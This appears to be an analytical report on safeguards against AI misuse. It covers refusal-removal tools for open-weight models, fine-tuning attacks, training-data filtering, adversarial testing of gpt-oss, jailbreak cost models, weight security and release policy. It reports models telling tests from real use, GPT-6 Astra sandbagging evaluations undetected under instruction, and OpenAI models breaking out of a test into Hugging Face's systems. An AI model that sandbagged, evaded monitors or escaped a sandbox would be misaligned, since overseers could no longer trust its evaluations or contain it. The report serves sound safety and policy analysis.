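Free software can now remove a model's refusals without retraining. The Financial Times used one such tool to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' republication of the investigation. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that the tool had worked on Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of that model's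 release. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

The download figure doesn't show how many people want to cause harm, since many users may just dislike refusals. The newspaper and the safety group Alice found that altered models answered questions about biological weapons and malware, but the article doesn't report whether the answers were accurate or told an attacker anything new. The article strongly supports the claim that removing refusals takes almost no effort, but it offers little evidence about whether the altered models make attackers more capable.

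Attackers don't need to use the tool themselves. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto startup that offers a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, without many of the usual safeguards. The Telegram attacker who gave up on a model that kept refusing only had to switch to an "uncensored" one. Davies says the UK AI Security Institute has seen much less progress in safeguards against attackers who can alter the weights directly.

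### Fine-tuning services

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the developer does the training and hosts the result. The customer can change the model's behaviour this way, including its refusals, but the developer can still inspect the examples, run its classifiers on the fine-tuned model's answers, monitor how the customer uses the model and delete it.

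Inspecting the examples isn't enough, because harmless data can weaken refusals too. Casper and colleagues note that several researchers have demonstrated tampering through such services. The developer should therefore test each customised model before the customer can use it, with the same harmful requests and jailbreaks it used on the original. It should also check that its internal probes still work, since fine-tuning may change the signals they were trained to detect. If a model fails these tests, the developer can withdraw the customer's access, which it can't do once someone has downloaded the weights.

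### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers of open models have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier protections with at most a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien's team instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

Their filter works in two stages. The first searches each training document for terms common in research on dangerous biology and flags any document with at least two. The second runs a small classifier on the flagged documents to select which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version used only the first stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

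The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, so the researchers also built a version of the test without the many questions that other models could guess from the answers alone.

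O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by training them on about 305 million tokens of the missing kind of biology, over 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best protections added after training. Training on unrelated text, which quickly broke those protections, had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The filtering also caused no measurable loss of ability outside biology. However, it removed many harmless documents, and O'Brien and colleagues caution that this could affect the models in ways that standard tests miss.

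However, the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the limiting factor. Their biology text came from a larger project called WMDP, and they point out that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because it also covers other subjects and the writing of test questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

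The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. A second protection, called circuit breaking, stopped the models from using the abstracts by scrambling their internal signals when they processed a forbidden subject. But no combination of protections worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

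O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with a search tool may provide little uplift in such cases, because a person could search directly. This is true of someone who can understand what they find, but a novice may need help understanding a technical paper and working out how it applies. A filtered model with good general reasoning might still provide that help.

Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to network defence. A model that never learned how attackers exploit software would be little help in repairing it, so filtering seems a much better option for biology than for cybersecurity.

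### What the 2026 studies add

Several later studies tried to remove knowledge more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the result was only as bad as training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that matter most are hundreds of times larger than the ones tested.

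Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that models without dangerous knowledge might be too "naive" to notice when someone was using them maliciously. Rathi and Radford's findings answer only part of this objection to filtering. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, but recognising a medical question is easier than recognising a malicious purpose.

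Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and then, at regular intervals during training, ran the learning process in reverse on some of them, so that the model became worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. For a model with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after the new method, about 20 times as many. The method also reduced the model's knowledge of biology, but less than its knowledge of medicine.

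Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. The result for filtering alone also looks far worse than the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues reported. The studies used different filters and models, but much of the gap may come from what they measured. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers quickly, which improves its predictions, without learning enough facts to answer exam questions. Anyone who claims a protection is durable should therefore say which ability the attacker failed to recover.

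A third method puts the dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a model and trained each mainly on one subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Deleting a module removed most of the model's ability in that subject, and the model then resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data. The retraining used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the ability.

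The main attraction is that one training run produces several versions. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and let verified scientists use the complete model on the developer's own computers. With ordinary filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method from Anthropic and its research fellows, which confines knowledge of a subject to certain parameters and then sets them to zero.

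Filtering training data is already the usual safeguard for open models of genetic and protein sequences. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. But according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which set out to measure how well this protection survives retraining, nobody had tested that before. *Position* (2026), a paper on the dual-use potential of alignment techniques, warns that filtering can also be misused, because whoever controls the filter can suppress any information they don't want a model to learn.

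### Testing the model an attacker could build

If attackers can remove refusals in minutes, developers can learn almost nothing about an open model's danger by testing how often it refuses. They need to remove the refusals, train the model to be as harmful as possible, and then measure what it can do.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained the model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which nearly eliminated its refusals without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking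 contests.

One biology test shows why this was necessary. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than human experts.

| Test area | How the altered gpt-oss did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | Strong on written questions, below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all tests but one, where it led by one point |
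| Biology, tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average | About 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking contests | Little or no improvement from the extra training | Below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints | o3 also had none |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below that level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss after also considering how much it would add to what other open models could already do.

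This was a much better test than counting refusals, but "worst-case" is too strong a name for it. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like their own attacks can only set a lower bound on the worst that could happen, and the same applies here. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their supporting software simple. They also didn't retrain the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

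An open model may also become more dangerous after release, because people will keep improving the software around it for years. Many of the failures in hacking came from a lack of general competence, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and better software might fix some of these. The developer of a hosted model can repeat its tests and add restrictions as attackers' tools improve. For an open model, the test before release has to allow for tools that don't exist yet, so the developer should release the model only if it scores well below the danger level.

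OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, removing some hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. In the study, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering didn't work, but it is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because a model that gets half as much text on a subject can still learn most of it.

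### How far open models trail closed ones

Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for how well open models resist tampering, puts the gap at only several months. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that by October, researchers were saying open-weight models were helping China close the gap with the United States.

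The danger levels that worried developers in 2025 are therefore probably within reach of open models now. OpenAI began treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, longer ago than any of these estimates of the gap. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If open models are 6 to 12 months behind in that skill too, one with similar abilities should appear between October 2026 and April 2027. These dates are rough because the gap may well differ between skills, but they suggest that strict guardrails on a closed model mainly give defenders time to repair software before everyone has the same capabilities.

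### The argument over open release

Kimi K3 set off a public argument about whether the US government should restrict open models. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued against restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, with OpenAI joining late.

One reason to release a model's weights is to let outsiders study it. They can examine its internal signals, retrain it and publish what they find, whereas researchers studying a closed model depend on the access its developer gives them. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study and attack them.

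The letter also says that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Bianco described a hosted model refusing to help in the middle of an investigation. An open model would solve that problem because the security team could set its own rules. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, its customers lost access at once. A company running an open model on its own computers would keep access even if a provider or a government made a similar decision.

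That is also the main argument against release. The letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. If someone discovers a year later that a model can help make a weapon, no one can withdraw it.

Anthropic, which didn't sign, opposes a ban on open models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admits that this would need China's cooperation. He also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker might be able to make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and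 distribute.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services that benefit from free models. Their arguments are still worth judging separately for each danger. The argument that free models help defenders is fairly strong in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can distribute a fix within days. It is weak in biology, because finding a weakness in the human immune system doesn't let anyone fix it. A developer could reasonably publish a model with considerable hacking skill while removing its knowledge of dangerous viruses.

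### Protecting the weights of a closed model

According to the open letter, closed models "can be breached". A stolen closed model could be more dangerous than a published one. A careful developer tests an open model assuming that attackers will remove its refusals, and releases it only if the risk without them seems tolerable. The same developer may give a closed model far more dangerous abilities, expecting classifiers, account checks and monitoring to control their use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would get the hacking skills that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

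Weight security therefore belongs among the safeguards against misuse, and a safety case that relies on classifiers should also explain why attackers won't get the weights. The most likely thieves are states and well-funded criminals, who can bribe an employee or break into a network and can afford the computers needed to run a large model. If they then published the weights, far less capable attackers could use them too.

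Developers can limit the number of people and machines with access to the weights, encrypt stored copies, and require two people to approve any transfer. They can also limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. At 10 megabits a second, copying a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice.

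Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights also protects a closed model, because it is one of the few safeguards that remain if someone steals the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter its model and then let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing information. The filtered model's ability to use information in the prompt would then become an advantage. Someone who stole only the weights would still have to find that information elsewhere. Removable modules could serve the same purpose if the developer stored them on separate, better-protected machines.

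None of this prevents distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a better model's answers. Distillation requires only ordinary access to the hosted model, and Amodei says many of the companies doing it on a large scale publish the weights of their own models. Some of a closed model's abilities can therefore end up in an open model without anyone stealing weights. This makes the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic bans for copying Claude a misuse problem as well as a commercial one.

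## How to decide on release when guardrails are expected to fail

It can be reasonable to release a model even if attackers will sometimes get past its guardrails. The developer has to estimate how often they will succeed and how much harm they will do that they couldn't have done otherwise, then decide whether that risk is low enough to accept. Most testing measures only how hard the guardrails are to beat. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

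*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to relate the two. It describes a hypothetical developer whose hosted assistant, without safeguards, could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer sets a limit on the expected harm it will accept, such as a number of deaths a year, and must show that the assistant with safeguards stays below it. The attackers in the example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and each spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

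### From testers' hours to expected harm

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that such an attacker would need answered. Testers try to get answers in any order, and they may use anything a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks bought on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. This produces a curve for each tester that shows how the requests fulfilled increase with time spent. The developer pays testers more for breaking the safeguards and doesn't give them shares in the company, because someone who would profit from the release has a reason not to try hard.

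Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer lets the testers continue and, for each ban they would have received, adds the time a real attacker would lose. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

An "uplift model" then converts the testers' time into harm. The expected harm in a year is:

R = a × D × ∫ s(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function s(t) is an attacker's chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how attackers vary in the time they are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with the guarded assistant released and again without it, and the difference is the uplift:

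U = R(released) − R(not released)

(The paper's formula for the second case prints the success curve for the unguarded assistant, evidently by mistake, since its definitions call for the curve with no assistant.)

Tests of the unguarded model give a success curve p(t). The curve for the guarded model, g(t), is the same curve with delays added:

g(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests answered so far, Q is the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent getting past the safeguards for those requests. An attacker who faces safeguards makes the same progress as one who doesn't, but later, and some will give up first.

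The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and the attacker can use five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If the attacker spends three days finding a jailbreak that then keeps working, the project takes 23 days, and few people will be deterred. If the developer blocks every jailbreak after one day of use, the attacker needs 20 of them at three days each, which adds 60 days for a total of 80. If half of all attackers would spend 20 days but only 5% would spend 80, the safeguards deter 90% of those who would otherwise have finished.

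The time needed to find the first jailbreak therefore matters less than how often the attacker has to find another. The UK AI Security Institute's expert took more than seven hours to break one leading model's biology safeguards. That adds about one working day to a 20-day project, and copying a published jailbreak adds even less, so most of the deterrence has to come from patches and bans.

The developer keeps testing after release, because many more people can now look for jailbreaks and share them. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak to check whether a month is short enough. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices need a long time to finish an attempt. They acknowledge that a month would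 be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

### The assumptions most likely to fail

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say some of its assumptions are false. They recommend choosing pessimistic values to compensate, though they warn that too much pessimism would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. Pessimistic values help with uncertain numbers, but they help less if the model leaves out the way an attack happens.

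The assumption that attempts are independent and arrive at a fixed rate is especially doubtful. A public jailbreak helps every attacker at once and may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The simulation of a sudden jailbreak has the same problem because it keeps the number of attempts constant.

The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant. Real attackers may split up their requests or send the revealing ones to a more permissive AI model. A test that counts how many harmful requests get answered could then overestimate how much the safeguards delay attackers.

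The request set may also be incomplete. Cybersecurity has too many routes to harm to list, so Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are particularly easy or close to legitimate work, on the theory that someone who can't get help with those won't get help with the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so many developers would have no good starting point for a request set.

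The imaginary developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, while Anthropic's two major repairs of 2026 each took two weeks or more. If each jailbreak in the invented project above lasted two weeks instead of a day, the attacker would need only two and could finish in 26 days. A developer who copies this safety case but not its repair speed would get very little deterrence from it.

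Two claims about the model itself have become harder to defend since 2025. One is that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as it does after release. Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by arguing that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could leave dangerous capabilities undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when the company pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. Astra did this under instruction, so the result isn't evidence that it hid anything in its real tests, but developers can no longer assume that a model is incapable of underperforming undetected.

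The other claim is that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. A state that stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so this claim depends on weight security. The safety case also needs separate arguments about experts and state teams, because the uplift model covers only novices.

Even with these faults, the method is better than reporting how many hours testers spent and leaving readers to decide whether that is a lot. It shows which estimates the conclusion depends on, so a critic can change one and recalculate.

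### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a year try to carry out some kind of cyberattack, and 1% of them succeed using tools that already exist. An unguarded model would raise the success rate to 5%, adding 40 successes to the existing 10. Now suppose guardrails stop 90% of these people from getting any benefit from the model. Those 900 people would still succeed 1% of the time with other tools, and the remaining 100 would succeed 5% of the time. There would be 14 successes in total, so the model would add only four.

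Then someone publishes a jailbreak that removes all deterrence until the developer patches it two weeks later. The model adds successes at a rate of four a year for 50 weeks and 40 a year for two weeks. The total for the year is 4 × 50/52 + 40 × 2/52, or about 5.4.

| Situation | Successes the model adds in a year |
|---|---|
| No guardrails | 40 |
| Guardrails deter 90% all year | 4 |
| The same, with two weeks of no deterrence | 5.4 |
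| The same, with eight weeks of no deterrence | 9.5 |
| Two weeks of no deterrence, with five times as many attackers in those weeks | 13.1 |

Unlike the rows above it, the last row assumes that a jailbreak attracts attackers. About 38 people would normally try in any two weeks. If the publicity brings in another 154, and 5% of them succeed, they add 7.7 successes to the 5.4. A developer planning for bypass should therefore spend some of its budget on finding jailbreaks before they become public and fixing them quickly, even if the same money could make the guardrails slightly stronger on an ordinary day.

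Whether 5.4 extra successes are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If each one is a fraud that costs its victims $50,000, the expected damage is about $270,000 a year, which is small compared with the benefits of a model that millions of people use. Most people would probably accept that risk, as they do with email and online banking.

The answer is very different if one success is catastrophic. Suppose there is one would-be attacker a year instead of 1,000, with the same success rates, and a success kills a million people. With guardrails that deter 90% of attackers and fail completely for two weeks, the model adds 0.0054 successes a year, or roughly one every 185 years. That is about 5,400 expected deaths a year, even though the developer could easily never see an attack.

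Suppose the developer will accept no more than ten expected deaths a year, which is still a lot for one product. The guardrails would have to deter 99.975% of attackers, or fail completely for only a little over two hours a year and work perfectly the rest of the time. No evidence about existing guardrails comes close to showing that they can meet either requirement. The 1% and 5% success rates are probably much too high for a novice trying to start a pandemic, but even if both were 100 times lower, the original guardrails would leave 54 expected deaths a year.

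Testing can't measure a risk as small as one catastrophe every 10,000 years, so a developer who concludes that a model adds that much risk is relying almost entirely on expert judgement. For catastrophic harms, guardrails should therefore be only part of the case for release. The developer also needs protections that still work after a jailbreak, such as leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

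### The options between release and refusal

A developer whose estimate comes out too high doesn't have to abandon the model. It can change who gets which capabilities, and when.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General release with guardrails | Single successes do limited harm, and repairs are fast | Anyone can search for a jailbreak |
| Restricted release | Professionals need the help and can prove who they are | Stolen accounts, insiders, excluded researchers |
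| Early access for defenders | Defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar help | Achieves little where no quick fix exists |
| Delay | The developer can name the safeguard it is waiting for | Rivals may catch up in the meantime |
| No release | One success could be catastrophic and other measures leave too much risk | Honest users lose the benefits, and thieves could still take the weights |

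OpenAI combined several of these for Astra. In early August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During one test on recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Chrome, it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

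OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later. It reserved the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and planned to extend it to members of Daybreak Blue afterwards. The delay was partly about misuse and partly about the models' own behaviour, since other OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

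Restricting the advanced features doesn't remove the underlying ability from the public version, so this release still depended heavily on guardrails. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% isn't the final failure rate, because classifiers and monitoring may still stop an attacker from getting a useful result. But the refusal rate doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need or how much harm would follow, both of which an uplift model requires. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its announcement gives no figure for the remaining risk.

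OpenAI set the safeguards to be stricter at launch than it eventually wants them to be, and stricter still for accounts it considers high-risk. Anthropic had done much the same with Fable 5. Starting strict is better when the risk is uncertain, because a developer can later loosen a rule that proves too cautious but can't take back an answer that an attacker has already saved.

### If a rival offers the same help

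Withholding a model prevents less harm if attackers can get the same help from a competitor with weaker guardrails, but it may still prevent some. The uplift model's baseline is a world without this assistant, so it already includes every other model that attackers can use. If a rival's unguarded model has raised the success rate in the invented example to 5%, a second model with the same abilities adds no successes. If the rival has raised it only to 3%, an unguarded second model adds 20 successes, and one that deters 90% of attackers adds two.

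OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective".

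The conditions are sensible, but they don't solve the main problem, which is that every company can make the same argument about the others. Suppose two companies each offer an unguarded model that raises the success rate to 5%. Withdrawing either model alone would prevent no attacks, but withdrawing both would prevent 40 a year. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. A developer that uses the argument should also estimate the combined risk from all the models and say what it would do if a rival improved its guardrails.

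The rival's help also has to be equivalent in practice. A model that can explain an attack isn't a substitute for one that can carry it out. If the rival helps only after a jailbreak, the attacker still has to pay for the jailbreak, even if the price is as low as FAR.AI's estimate for Grok 4.5. The developer should remove both models' refusals, give them the same tasks, and compare the results.

The argument fails completely for capabilities that no rival has. If Astra can break into hardened systems that other available models can't, attackers can't get the same help from a competitor's weakly guarded model. The argument is therefore weakest for the newest and most capable models, where the release decision matters most.

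Delaying release can be worthwhile even if a rival later catches up. In the invented example, keeping an unguarded model private for the six months before an equal rival appears would prevent 20 successes. Defenders could also use those months to repair the systems that attackers would target, and the repairs would keep protecting people after the rival's release.

### Protection outside the model

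Guardrails can reduce only the successful attacks that a model adds. In the worked example, ten attacks a year succeed without the model, and refusing requests can't prevent those. Repairing the targets reduces both kinds of attack. If better software halves everyone's chance of success, the attacks that succeed without the model fall from 10 to 5 a year, and those added by the guarded model fall from 5.4 to 2.7, even with the two-week failure.

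Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their safety case but explain where they would fit. A measure can lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, as patching software does, or limit the damage if it succeeds, as backups do after a ransomware attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this kind of resilience as an alternative way to argue that a release is safe, and cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a US defence agency's project to protect critical infrastructure with AI.

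OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) argues that there is now a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix flaws before offensive capabilities become widely available. OpenAI wants governments to make developers, hosting services and users secure the systems they control, and to deal with old problems such as underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells the tools that defenders would use, but the argument fits what is known about how quickly open models follow closed ones.

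After a flaw is found, however, someone has to write a repair, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. A browser may update itself overnight, while a hospital scanner or a factory controller can go years without an update. A developer that relies on early access for defenders should count installed repairs, because a long list of discovered flaws doesn't make anyone safer and would be valuable to a thief.

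In biology, one of the best places to stop an attacker is where they buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works regardless of which model gave the advice or whether the attacker jailbroke it, because the attacker still needs physical material. But if some suppliers don't screen, attackers will go to them, so voluntary screening by most companies may protect much less than a rule that covers them all.

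Developers can't take full credit for these protections in a safety case unless they have checked that the protections work. The claim that DNA suppliers screen their orders needs evidence just as much as a claim about a classifier.

### What companies require of themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks, and a model at the Critical level needs such safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

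Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues note that Anthropic first activated the policy's third level, ASL-3, for a model it released in May 2025. It did so as a precaution, before establishing that the model was dangerous enough to require that level. Applying stricter safeguards as a precaution is a good rule when tests are inconclusive, because waiting for proof of danger would mean releasing the model without them.

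Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for a detailed argument that the safeguards reduce risk to an adequate level. It proposes giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than a paid tester. It would also keep the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. The paper is a research plan, which is less of a commitment than a company policy.

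The three companies agree on a good deal, including that dangerous capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards before release. But they don't define the crucial words "sufficiently" and "adequate", which could mean one expected death a year or a thousand. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they assessed scored even 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They also found phrases such as "may consider" attached to major decisions like pausing development, and seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that combined the best practices already used in the industry would have scored 54% overall, so companies could make much of the improvement without new ideas.

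These scores describe policies from 2025, which companies have since been revising. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously and was preparing a new version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results). It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new and unexpected abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. That difficulty is real, but a company can state how much harm it would accept long before it can calculate the risk precisely.

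### What the law requires

The law in Europe and California mostly requires companies to write down their own rules and follow them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage serious risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signatories are supposed to decide in advance which risks are acceptable and go ahead only if a model meets that standard, but they largely set the standard themselves.

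California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law may give companies a reason to promise less, because vague promises are hard to break. The fine is also small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though a public finding that it had ignored its safety rules could hurt it more.

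OpenAI has a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. This framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the *Preparedness Framework*, and it depends on legal thresholds for computing power. Anyone checking whether OpenAI has kept its commitments therefore has to read both documents and work out which one each commitment falls under.

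US federal law doesn't require a safety case or a licence before release. According to Lawfare's October analysis, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But the government used export controls that same month to force Fable 5 offline, so a company that declines to cooperate can't be sure its model will stay available.

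Congress may replace this with formal rules. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in December 2026, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would take the final decision away from a company with money at stake, but the regulator would still have to decide how much expected harm to allow and how to estimate it.
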